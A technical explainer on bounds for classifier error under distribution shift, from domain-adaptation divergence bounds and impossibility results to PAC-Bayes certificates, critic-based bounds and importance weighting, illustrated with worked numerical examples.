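Applying the bound in both directions limits how much worse ordinary training can do than the best rule in the class. The rule that does best in deployment has a training error of at most its deployment error plus d + λ, and the rule with the lowest training error can have no higher training error than that. Moving from training back to deployment adds another d + λ, so the trained rule's deployment error is within 2d + 2λ of the best in the class. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, give this version with an extra term for the limited sample. They call it loose because it doesn't take into account any attempt to adapt the rule.

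### Estimating the distance

Since d involves no labels, one can estimate it from unlabelled inputs from training and deployment by training a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier must draw its boundary around a region where two rules in the class disagree. The estimate is 1 minus the smallest achievable sum of two error rates, the share of training inputs classified as deployment and the share of deployment inputs classified as training. In the two-group example, a classifier that marks group B as "deployment" and group A as "training" gets 10% of training inputs and 40% of deployment inputs wrong, which gives a distance of 0.5.

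With m unlabelled inputs from each place and a class of VC dimension v, the sampling margin on d that Redko and colleagues report is, without the factor of two,

2·√( (2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

or about 10 points for thresholds with 10,000 inputs from each place and δ = 0.05.

The estimate depends heavily on the class. Redko and colleagues show two intermingled data sets that a linear classifier fails to separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the data sets are close for the linear class and far apart for the nonlinear one. Enlarging the class can raise d, because it has more pairs of rules that might disagree, and lower λ, because it has more rules that might do well on both distributions.

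*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) points out that finding the best classifier can also take infeasibly long, even for simple classes. A worse classifier makes the distributions look closer than they are, so the resulting error bound may be too low.

### The two-group example

Suppose group A makes up 90% of training cases and 40% of deployment cases, and group B makes up the rest. If two rules disagree on a share p_A of group A and a share p_B of group B, they disagree on 0.9·p_A + 0.1·p_B of training cases and 0.4·p_A + 0.6·p_B of deployment cases. These shares differ by 0.5·|p_B − p_A|. The distance d is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules being considered, so it is half the largest gap between the two groups' disagreement rates.

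If the class contains two rules that agree on all of group A and disagree on all of group B, d is 0.5, the same as the total variation distance. The bound is then 4.8% + 50% + λ, which is no better than the 54.8% bound in the first section.

Now suppose that every pair of rules in the class disagrees equally often on both groups. Then d is 0, although the deployment error of 18.8% is almost four times the training error. The bound still holds, so λ must cover the gap of 14 percentage points, and the errors on each group show that it is at least 19.6%. The best possible alternative to h corrects all of its mistakes on group A, which are 2% of that group. It then also disagrees with h on 2% of group B, so it can correct at most 2 of the 30 points of error there. Its errors are 0% on group A and 28% on group B, or 2.8% in training and 16.8% in deployment, which add up to 19.6%. The bound on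 h's deployment error is therefore at least 24.4%. Someone who took the zero distance as proof of safety would have expected an error of 4.8%.

### Discrepancy, and a version for one rule

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended the distance to other losses in *Domain Adaptation* (2009). Their discrepancy uses the expected loss of one rule measured against another, instead of the probability that the two disagree. For the 0–1 loss, it equals d. It also applies to rules that predict a number, as long as the loss is bounded and symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

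They also took a different route through the proof. Write t for the best rule in training and b for the best in deployment. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, their bound for the 0–1 loss is

err_D(h) ≤ dis_T(h, t) + d + err_D(b) + dis_T(t, b)

The gain is largest when the same rule is best in both training and deployment. Suppose that rule has a training error of 10% and a deployment error of 12%, and the learner finds it. The two disagreement terms are then zero and the new bound is 12% + d. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 10% + d + 22%, because it includes the rule's training error twice. But neither bound is always tighter. If some compromise rule errs on 2% of cases in both training and deployment, λ is at most 4%, whereas dis_T(t, b) can be large if the best rule for training and the best rule for deployment have little in common.

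A further refinement keeps the learner's own rule fixed. The proof compares h only with one other rule at a time, so it never needs the worst pair in the class. It also needs only increases in disagreement. This gives a smaller distance,

disc(h) = max over f in the class of ( Pr_D(h ≠ f) − Pr_T(h ≠ f) )

and the same bound holds with disc(h) in place of d. In the two-group example, the comparison with a perfect rule would contribute 0.5 × (30% − 2%) = 14 points, exactly the gap between 4.8% and 18.8%. Nobody knows which rule is perfect, however, so the maximum has to run over the whole class. If the class contains a rule that agrees with h on all of A and disagrees on all of B, disc(h) goes back up to 50 points.

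### Why the joint error cannot be dropped

We can estimate the training error and the distance without deployment labels, but not λ. Many authors have looked for bounds without such a term, but about two-thirds of the entries in the survey's table of bounds still have one. Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough on its own for learning under covariate shift.

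In both theorems, for any tolerance, however small, there are a labelled training distribution and a distribution of deployment inputs on which any learner can fail. For each learner, and any number of labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment inputs, some labelling of the deployment inputs satisfies the theorem's premises and gives a deployment error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The theorem about a small distance applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The theorem about a small λ applies to classes that contain a chain of nested rules, as the class of thresholds does.

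The case of a small distance can be worked out in full using an example adapted from the survey. The example has 200 points on a line, numbered in order from 1. Deployment uses the 100 odd-numbered points, each equally often, and training uses the 100 even-numbered ones. The rules are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. All the training points have label 0.

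Two thresholds disagree only on the points between them. Those points are consecutive and alternate between odd and even, so the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. Therefore d is 0.01.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the deployment points | all 0 | all 1 |
| Training error of "always 0" | 0% | 0% |
| Deployment error of "always 0" | 0% | 100% |
| Joint error λ | 0 | 0.99 |

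Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since each point has one fixed label. In World 2, one threshold is perfect in training and another is perfect in deployment, but no threshold does well in both. The best compromise is a threshold just after the first point, which classifies that deployment point correctly and the other 99 incorrectly. For "always 0", the bound is 0% + 1% + 99% = 100%, which equals its deployment error.

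The learner sees the same data in both worlds. Any rule it returns classifies each deployment point correctly in one world and incorrectly in the other, so the two deployment errors add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. More data of the same kind would not help. Adding more points to the line makes the distance between the training and deployment data as small as one likes.

World 2 may seem unrealistic, since its labels alternate all the way along the line. In practice, people who rely on the bound assume that some rule in the class does well on both the training and deployment data. This is often plausible. For example, people label the old and new CIFAR-10 images about equally well, so some sensible rule probably works for both. But the assumption depends on knowledge about deployment labels that can't be obtained from unlabelled data.

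Two points are enough to illustrate the other theorem, which concerns a small λ without a small distance. All training cases lie at 0.2 with label 1, and all deployment cases lie at 0.8. A threshold at 0.5 gives the deployment cases label 0, and a threshold at 0.9 gives them label 1. Both are perfect in training, so the learner can only guess which to use. Whichever deployment label is true, one of the thresholds fits both the training and deployment data, so λ is 0. The two thresholds agree on every training case and disagree on every deployment case, so d is 1.

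Redko and colleagues conclude that a small distance and a small λ are both necessary. This is true of guarantees, but some problems can be solved without them. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 everywhere else, and deployment uses only inputs above 0.99. The threshold with the lowest training error is at 0.97, and it misclassifies 1% of training cases and every deployment case. A threshold at 1 would misclassify 2% of training cases and no deployment cases, so λ is 0.02, while d is 0.99. But about 1% of the training cases come from the deployment region, and a learner that gave them more weight would find the right threshold. This solution requires the training and deployment inputs to overlap, which they do not in the two-point example.

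### How much data adaptation needs

Unlabelled deployment inputs can be essential even though they cannot replace λ. An example that the survey attributes to Ben-David and colleagues (2012) uses halfspaces and three points in a row. The outer points have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. Training uses all three equally often, while deployment uses the middle point and one of the outer ones, each half the time. No halfspace labels all three points correctly, but for either deployment pair some halfspace labels both correctly. A learner that must return a halfspace will therefore mislabel at least one point, and without deployment inputs it can't know which outer point is absent from deployment. If it guesses wrong, its deployment error is at least 50%. More labelled training cases would not help, even though no input is more than one and a half times as common in deployment as in training.

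Even with unlabelled deployment inputs, the number of cases needed can be enormous. Ben-David and Urner (2012) considered what looks like an easy problem. The class contains only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect in deployment. Covariate shift holds, the distance is zero, and no input is more than twice as common in deployment as in training. A single labelled deployment case would reveal the right rule. Without one, if |X| is the number of possible inputs, no algorithm can reach error ε with confidence 1 − δ for every such problem unless the labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases together number at least

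√( (1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X| )

With 40 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 940,000 cases. With 100 features it is about 10¹⁵.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday paradox. Suppose half of all inputs have label 1, half have label 0, and the labels follow no pattern. Training inputs are drawn from both halves, but deployment inputs come from only one. To find out which one, the learner needs a deployment input that also appears in its labelled training data. With |X| possible inputs, such a match becomes likely only after roughly √|X| draws. The VC dimension of this class is 1, so the VC dimension alone cannot determine how much data is needed for adaptation.

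Ben-David and Urner proved a similar limit for smoother labelling functions, which change by at most L per unit of distance on a d-dimensional cube, with (L + 1)^d in place of |X|. For L = 9 and 20 dimensions, the limit is almost nine billion cases. Both limits apply to the hardest problem that fits the assumptions, so a learner with more information about the labels may need far fewer cases.

Ben-David and colleagues analysed learners that minimise a weighted sum of the errors on labelled training and deployment cases. Under their bound, the best weight for the training data is zero once there are at least about v/(d + λ)² labelled deployment cases. For halfspaces in ten dimensions with d + λ = 0.2, that is 275 cases. This threshold comes from minimising an upper bound with rough constants, so it only roughly indicates when the training data start to do more harm than good.

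### Features that look alike in both places

The bound seems to support transforming the inputs into features whose distribution is the same in training and deployment, then training a rule on those features. The distance term disappears, and ordinary training keeps the first term small. Ganin and colleagues (2016) built a well-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network, in which one part of the network learns features and another is trained to classify, from those features, whether a case comes from training or deployment. The first part is trained to increase the second part's error.

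But λ depends on the features too. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) proves that fixing a feature map can never increase the distance or decrease λ, because it leaves only the rules that use those features. In the extreme case, a map that sends every input to the same value makes the distributions identical but leaves no useful rule. That failure would show up as a high training error, but Zhao and colleagues give an example of a failure that training error would not reveal.

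In their example, training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either set, so λ is 0 for the class of intervals. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every deployment input makes both sets of features uniform between 0 and 1, which reduces the distance to 0. But label 1 is now on the upper half in training and the lower half in deployment. Every rule on these features is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one of the two sets, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a rule with no training error is wrong on every deployment case.

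Replacing each deployment input x with 2 − x would have worked, because it also makes the features uniform between 0 and 1 and puts label 1 in the upper half in both training and deployment. The two maps give the same distance and the same training error, so the learner cannot tell from its data which one is better. Johansson and colleagues make the same point with inputs in a square, where the label is 1 in the upper half. Training uses the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and deployment uses the other two. The horizontal and vertical positions each have the same distribution in training and deployment, and each predicts the training labels perfectly, but the rule based on horizontal position gets every deployment label wrong.

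Matching the features also causes errors whenever the labels occur at different rates. Zhao and colleagues prove that

err_T + err_D ≥ ½·( JS(labels) − JS(features) )²

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the training and deployment distributions, a measure between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no label and perfectly matched features, a simpler argument gives a stronger result. A rule based on such features answers 1 equally often in both places. Its error in each place is at least the difference between the rate of its 1s and the true rate there, so the two errors add up to at least the difference between the two true rates.

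In the two-group example, suppose 5% of group A and 45% of group B have the disease. The disease rate is then 9% in training and 29% in deployment. With matched features, the training and deployment errors add up to at least 20 percentage points by the simple argument and at least 2.4 percentage points by the formula. The features can have the same distribution under a 90–10 mix and a 40–60 mix only if they have the same distribution within each group. They must therefore remove everything that distinguishes patients in A from those in B, which may include the signs a doctor would need to diagnose group B correctly.

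Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three digit-image datasets whose label frequencies differ. In the four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the deployment digits rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. The theory predicts this decline when training is long and label frequencies differ. But the decline could also come from overfitting to the training digits, so the curves alone are weak evidence that the difference in label frequencies caused it.

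One proposed bound replaces λ with a measure of how much the correct labelling differs between training and deployment. The theorem assumes that the correct labelling functions belong to the class. Without that assumption, the bound can fail. Under covariate shift the new term is zero, which leaves only the training error and the distance, and in World 2 of the 200-point example both are close to zero while the deployment error is 100%. When the assumption holds, λ is at most as large as the term that replaced it, so the new bound is no tighter than the old one.

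Johansson and colleagues raise another objection, which applies when the training inputs already cover the deployment inputs. They compare a problem in which every deployment input also occurs in training, but with a different frequency, with one in which part of the deployment distribution lies where there are no training data. Only the first can be solved reliably from the data, yet the maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance for matching features, is smaller for the second. They instead propose a measure of missing overlap, which is 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second. In their examples, training on the labelled data alone often did better than matching features. The two-group example is of the first kind, since both groups occur in training, although B is rare there.

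### Shift multiaccuracy

The bounds so far all add the rule's training error, or its disagreement with the best training rule, to a distance and a term for the unknown labels. If the best rule in the class has a training error of 10%, the usual bound for it is 10% + disc(h) + λ. Stavropoulos shows that training for a different target removes the 10% term.

The target is the shift multiaccuracy error of a rule h, defined as

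SMAE(h) = max over f in the class of ( Pr_D(h ≠ f) − Pr_T(y ≠ f) )

where y is the correct label. If it is close to zero, then h disagrees with each candidate f in deployment at most slightly more often than f errs in training. Calculating it takes labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment inputs, and no deployment labels. Replacing D with T in the first probability gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MAE(h), which researchers in algorithmic fairness and complexity theory already used. Two inequalities connect these quantities to the deployment error.

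1. SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc(h). For any f, the disagreement of h and f rises by at most disc(h) between training and deployment. In training, it exceeds the error of f by at most MAE(h).
2. err_D(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ. Let g be the rule that attains the joint error. As in step 1 of the earlier proof, err_D(h) ≤ err_D(g) + dis_D(h, g). By definition, dis_D(h, g) is at most err_T(g) + SMAE(h), and err_D(g) + err_T(g) is λ.

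Together they give err_D(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc(h) + λ. A 2018 algorithm by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum can bring MAE(h) close to zero, given a learner that finds nearly the best rule in the class despite noisy labels. The bound is then approximately disc(h) + λ.

MAE(h) can be close to zero even when every rule in the class makes mistakes, because h may answer at random and can imitate the noise in the labels. Suppose a rule g gives the right answer, but a random 10% of all labels are flipped. Let h follow g but flip a random 10% of its own answers. Then h disagrees with any other rule exactly as often as the labels do, so MAE(h) is 0. The older proof bounded the disagreement between h and g by the sum of their training errors, and here that disagreement is 10%.

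However, h can be a worse rule than g. If nothing changes between training and deployment and no rule in the class beats g, then λ is 20%. The older bound for g is 30% and the new bound for h is 20%, but g's actual error is 10% and h's is 18%, because h's flips only occasionally coincide with the label flips. Stavropoulos therefore lowers the bound but not necessarily the error. The bound also falls by at most the best achievable training error. If that error were 4.8% in the two-group example and the class could single out group B, a bound of 54.8% + λ would fall to 50% + λ.

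Stavropoulos keeps λ in the bound and proves that no bound of this form can be tighter. SMAE(h) equals the largest value of err_D(h) − λ over all possible labellings of the deployment inputs, so a bound of the form "λ plus something" that holds for every labelling must add at least SMAE(h). In the 200-point example, the rule "always 0" has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0.01 in both worlds, because the definition uses no deployment labels. Its deployment error is 0% in World 1 and 100% in World 2, and λ is the only term of the bound that differs between them.

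## What the bounds amount to for neural networks

Most of the bounds in the last section start from the error on the training distribution. They can give a useful bound on a neural network's deployment error only if there is already a useful bound on its error on the training distribution, and for a long time nobody could calculate one.

### Values without a shift

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard image networks can fit their training photographs perfectly even when the labels are random. A class that can fit every labelling of m training points has a VC dimension of at least m. With v = m, the VC formula in the first section gives a margin of more than 368 percentage points, however large m is. The same networks do well on new photographs when trained on correct labels. But a bound that depends only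 on the class and the number of cases must also hold for random labels, so it can't be informative when the labels are correct.

Compression is one way round this. If the trained network can be written in b bits, in a format chosen beforehand, then it is one of at most 2^b rules and the finite-class bound applies. With 60,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the description can be at most about 1,700 bits long for a margin of 10 points. A million parameters stored at 32 bits each would give a margin of about 1,360 points, so the network has to be compressed drastically.

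Another approach is to use a PAC-Bayes bound in which Q is the trained weights plus random noise. If the network still works with noisy weights, Q can be spread out, which keeps its divergence from P small. Dziugaite and Roy used this idea in 2017 to get informative bounds for networks with more parameters than training cases. Lotfi and colleagues later got informative bounds for language models by compressing the models.

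Recent bounds are still well above the measured error. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports upper bounds on the error of 8.8% to 10.3% for six networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits with 10,000 more for testing. For its convolutional networks, the bounds are 8.8% to 9.4%, while the error on the test images is 0.8% to 1.0%. These results improve on older PAC-Bayes bounds, which in the same comparison exceed 100% once a network has about 100,000 parameters. However, if the 10,000 test images can be held out from training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound of 2.2% for an observed error of 1.0%, at the same 95% confidence.

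Other new methods avoid measuring the network's size. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for a separately trained model and measures how often the network disagrees with it. Together, that bound and the disagreement rate limit the network's error, by step 1 of the proof in the last section. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) applies a simple nearest-neighbour classifier to the network's internal features and combines its held-out error with measures of agreement and stability.

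These certificates all apply to the distribution that the training data came from. If the rule in the two-group example had an upper bound of 8.8% on its training error, the crude inequalities from the first section would give an upper bound of 52.8% or 58.8% on its deployment error.

### Four bounds on shifted data

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, looked for a bound on deployment error that can be calculated in practice. They listed 25 from the literature and found none whose authors had computed it in full for a neural network. Twenty-two contain a term, such as λ, that can't be calculated without deployment labels, even under covariate shift and overlap (the condition that every deployment input could also occur in training). Many also contain a maximum over all rules in the class,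 which nobody can calculate for neural networks.

Two of the three remaining bounds measured the size of the class in ways that are infeasible for neural networks, so Breitholtz and Johansson replaced that part with a PAC-Bayes term. They added a fourth bound for comparison, although it needs deployment labels.

| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | Needs deployment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Weights each training mistake by its density ratio, and multiplies the PAC-Bayes divergence by the largest ratio | No |
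| Multiplicative | Multiplies both the divergence and the rate at which two random networks from Q err together by the largest ratio | No |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Adds a distance between the training and deployment images | No |
| Additive | Adds the change in how often two random networks from Q disagree, and the change in how often they err together | Yes |

Two tasks satisfy covariate shift and overlap by design. In the digit task, the network decides whether a digit is below 5. Some images are plain MNIST digits and others are digits blended with patches of photographs. In training, one in twelve images of the digit 0 is blended, two in twelve of the digit 1, and so on up to ten in twelve of the digit 9. Deployment swaps the blended and plain shares for each digit, so blended zeros are 11 times as common as in training.

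The other task is to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. The training set combines one collection of X-rays with 20% of a second, and deployment uses the remaining 80% of the second. Images from the second collection make up all of the deployment set but about 9% of the 246,072 training images, so the largest density ratio is again about 11.

All four bounds exceeded 100% on both tasks when P took no account of the data. The divergence was too large, because training quickly moves a network's weights far from any distribution chosen without seeing data. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore used a data-dependent prior, a method that Dziugaite and colleagues had developed for problems without a shift:

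1. Set aside a random part of the training data, for example 30%.
2. Train the network on that part for one pass, and centre P on the resulting weights.
3. Continue training from there on all the training data, and centre Q on the final weights.
4. Calculate the bound using only the other 70%.

The bound remains valid because the cases in step 4 were not used to choose P. They may influence Q, since a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every Q at once. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same variance in every weight, KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. Step 3 starts where step 2 ended, so the distance is short. Setting cases aside to choose P leaves fewer for calculating the bound, and in the experiments the bounds rose again when the share set aside was large.

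With β for the largest density ratio and γ for a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand, the importance-weighting bound is

average deployment error under Q ≤ (1/γ)·(weighted sample error under Q) + β·( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

Because of the factor β, even a moderate divergence loosens the bound considerably. In the X-ray task, with 30% of the data set aside, γ = ½ and δ = 0.05, the divergence can be at most about 780 if the last term is to stay within 10 points. Without a shift, the limit would be about 8,600.

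The bound is much tighter in the two-group example, because the class of rules is small and the ratios are known. Let P be uniform over the 1,000 rules, and let Q put all its weight on the rule the learner picked. If the weighted sample error equals its expected value of 18.8%, then γ = 0.9 gives a bound of 24.2%. The crude inequality with the largest ratio gave 42.6% from the sample.

With data-dependent priors, some of the bounds fell below 100% on both image tasks. The additive bound was the lowest, but much of it could come from the term that needs deployment labels. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as low and needs no such labels. The multiplicative bound was usually higher because it scales up every mistake by the largest ratio, including mistakes on images that are rare in deployment. In the bound based on maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the raw images dominated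 at first, and training the network can't reduce that distance. As training went on, the divergence grew and raised all four bounds.

These results come from favourable conditions. Breitholtz and Johansson knew the exact density ratios because they had mixed the data themselves, and they shrank most of the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels. The guarantee also covers a network with random noise in its weights, which differs slightly from the network a hospital would install. Even under these conditions, the bounds were too loose to indicate when to stop training, since their lowest values did not coincide with the lowest deployment error.

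### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get lower values by making an assumption about the correct labels. For two rules h and f, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, f) = dis_D(h, f) − dis_T(h, f)

which is how much more often the two disagree in deployment than in training. Let y* be the function that gives every case its correct label. The error of h is its rate of disagreement with y*, so

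err_D(h) = err_T(h) + Δ(h, y*)

This identity needs no assumptions, but Δ(h, y*) is unknown without deployment labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a "critic", a second classifier trained to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. They then assume that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, f) for the critic f that this training finds. In other words, the correct labels are no worse for h than the labels of the critic. With m labelled training cases and n unlabelled deployment inputs, all held back from the training of both h and f, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ

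err_D(h) ≤ sample error of h + sample value of Δ(h, f) + √( (m + 4n)·ln(1/δ) / (2mn) )

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each deployment input contributes 1 to the total if h and f disagree and 0 if they agree. Each training case contributes −1, 0 or 1, because the formula adds the mistakes of h and subtracts its disagreements with f. That range is twice as wide, so n has a factor of 4. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 0.01, the term is 3.4 points. Some test sets had as few as 68 images, which raises the term to more than 18 points.

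If the critic were the best in its class, Δ(h, f) would equal disc(h), the one-rule distance from the last section. The bound would then be err_T(h) + disc(h), with no λ. The assumption takes the place of λ, and it can fail just as badly. In World 2 of the 200-point example, every threshold has a discrepancy of at most 0.01 with "always 0", but the correct labels have a discrepancy of 1.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that such worlds are unlikely, because nobody chooses the correct labels to increase h's error and earlier studies suggest that a linear classifier on a network's features can often do well after a shift. They therefore use linear critics, which take as input either the network's features or its logits, the scores it gives each class.

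How useful the bound is depends on the choice of critics. In the two-group example, the true discrepancy is 14 points, and the assumption holds if the critic disagrees with h at least 28 points more often on group B than on group A. Before the sampling term is added, a critic with a difference of exactly 28 points gives a bound of 18.8%, which is the true deployment error, while a critic that agrees with h on all of A and disagrees on all of B gives 54.8%. If no available critic reaches 28 points, the bound is too low.

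Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on shifts in 11 image collections, with δ = 0.01. They compared it with methods that estimate the error from the network's confidence but don't claim an upper bound. The last column of figures covers networks trained to make training and deployment features look alike, which the first two columns exclude.

| Method | Average distance from true error | True error no higher than predicted | Same, for networks trained to match features |
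|---|---|---|---|
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic using logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 41.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 25.6% | 18.3% |

The confidence-based estimates are closer on average but usually too low. Adding a safety margin learned from the other data sets narrows the difference. With this margin, average thresholded confidence was at least as high as the true error in 94.4% of cases, and the average gap between the two was also 15.0 points. When it fell below the true error, it did so by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic using logits.

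The failures in the last column are predictable. Any critic with a large discrepancy Δ can also be used to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, by guessing "training" where it agrees with h and "deployment" where it disagrees. When the two sets are equally large, the guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Training the features to make such guesses less accurate therefore reduces the critic's discrepancy, but it does not necessarily reduce the error of h.

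Checking the assumption for a given shift requires labels from deployment. Using such labels, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it with near certainty for 55.7% of the larger test sets when the critic used all features, and for 25.7% when it used logits. Results for the other test sets were inconclusive. Someone with that many labels could measure the error directly, so these checks are useful mainly as evidence about similar shifts in future.

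### When training misses the best critic

A critic can also fail because its training doesn't reach the maximum discrepancy. Gradient-based training can't work directly with a count of disagreements, so Rosenfeld and Garg train on a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, a critic that optimises this substitute perfectly may still miss the largest discrepancy, in which case the reported bound is too low.

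The error arises on inputs that are only somewhat more common in deployment. Let r be the frequency of an input in training divided by its frequency in deployment. A critic maximises the discrepancy by disagreeing with h wherever r is below 1. With K classes, the critic that minimises the substitute agrees with h wherever r is above K/(2K − 2). The two thresholds are equal for two classes, but the second is 0.56 for ten classes and approaches 0.5 as K grows.

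Suppose there are ten classes, and group B makes up 40% of training cases and 60% of deployment cases, a milder shift than in the main example. Then r is 0.67 on group B and 1.5 on group A. The best critic disagrees with h on all of B, which gives a discrepancy of 20 points. But the critic that minimises the substitute agrees with h everywhere, so its discrepancy is zero and the bound is just the training error plus the sampling term.

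Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for the deployment inputs, −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the class chosen by h. They claim to prove that optimising it always gives the largest discrepancy, but the proof has a gap when there are more than two classes. In the 40–60 example, the combined loss is lowest when q is 40% on group B. A critic that puts the other 60% on a single class disagrees with h, as it should. But the loss is the same if the critic spreads the 60% evenly over nine classes, and it then still agrees with h because each of those classes gets less than 7%. Marchant and colleagues miss this case because they assume that the critic's preferred class has a probability above one half, which is guaranteed only for two classes.

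The new loss finds better critics in practice. It achieved the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Among networks trained to match features, the bound fell below the true error 6 times with the new loss and 13 times with the old one. With both losses, however, the bounds failed more often than δ allows when δ was small. Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the deployment images to make the bounds fail. The more images they altered, the further the bounds fell below the true error, though the new loss still gave the fewest failures.

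A better critic also raises the bound, often to the point where it is useless. The table shows some results from a further 17 unaltered shifts.

| Training data → deployment data | True error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100 → motion-blurred images | 35.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Satellite images, 2002–12 → 2016–18 | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
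| Wildlife cameras → other cameras | 26.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Objects in 13 categories → other kinds of object in the same categories | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |

Over all 17 shifts, the true error averages 39%, the old bound 71% and the new one 80%. The new bound reaches 100% in seven cases and the old one in three. In the last row of the table, the new bound is below the true error, while the old bound holds in all 17 cases. Marchant and colleagues computed each value only once and warn against comparing individual rows. But the averages suggest that the old bound is tighter partly because its critics had not found the largest discrepancy.

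## Reweighting training data and the need for overlap

Rosenfeld and Garg's critic substitutes for the missing deployment labels. Under covariate shift, the training labels can also do this if each training case is weighted by the ratio of its input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Later work usually traces its use against covariate shift to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

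### Why the weights work

The weight of an input x is its density ratio, w(x) = D(x)/T(x). The expected weighted loss of a rule h on a training case is the sum, over all inputs and labels, of T(x)·T(y|x)·w(x)·ℓ(h(x), y). Two substitutions turn it into the deployment error:

1. T(x)·w(x) = D(x), so the sum equals the sum of D(x)·T(y|x)·ℓ(h(x), y).
2. T(y|x) = D(y|x), so it equals the sum of D(x)·D(y|x)·ℓ(h(x), y), which is err_D(h).

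Line 1 requires overlap, because w(x) is undefined where deployment inputs occur but T(x) is zero. Line 2 is the covariate-shift assumption. In the two-group example, group A cases get weight 4/9 and group B cases get weight 6. The weighted training error is 0.9 × 4/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6 × 30% = 18.8%, which equals the deployment error.

The weights can also change which rule the learner picks. Without weights, it picks the rule described earlier that is always right on group A but errs on 40% of group B. With weights, that rule's error is 24%, so the learner picks the original rule instead. But if some rule in the class were right on every case, the learner would pick it with or without weights, and weighting would only add noise. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that Shimodaira already drew this distinction.

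### The price in cases

Weighted averages are noisier than ordinary ones because a few cases have much of the weight. If the losses all have the same variance, weighting multiplies the variance of their average by s, the mean squared weight. An average of m weighted cases is therefore about as noisy as an average of m/s unweighted ones, and m/s is called the effective sample size. In the example, s is 0.9 × (4/9)² + 0.1 × 6² = 3.78, so 10,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 2,650.

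That rule of thumb is too optimistic here because most of the decision rule's mistakes fall in group B, where the weights are large. The weighted estimate of the decision rule's error is therefore only as precise as an estimate from about 1,460 labelled deployment cases.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn the mean squared weight into a guarantee. They replace Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which takes the variance into account. For N rules, m training cases and known weights no larger than β, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

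err_D(h) ≤ weighted sample error + 2β·ln(N/δ)/(3m) + √( 2s·ln(N/δ)/m )

The largest weight appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/m, so the mean square of the weights usually matters more. The table gives the margin for 1,000 rules, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, with the deployment mix held at 40–60.

| Group B's share of training | Weight of a group B case | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
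| 10% | 6 | 2,650 | 9.0 points |
| 1% | 60 | 277 | 30.7 points |
| 0% | none exists | none | none |

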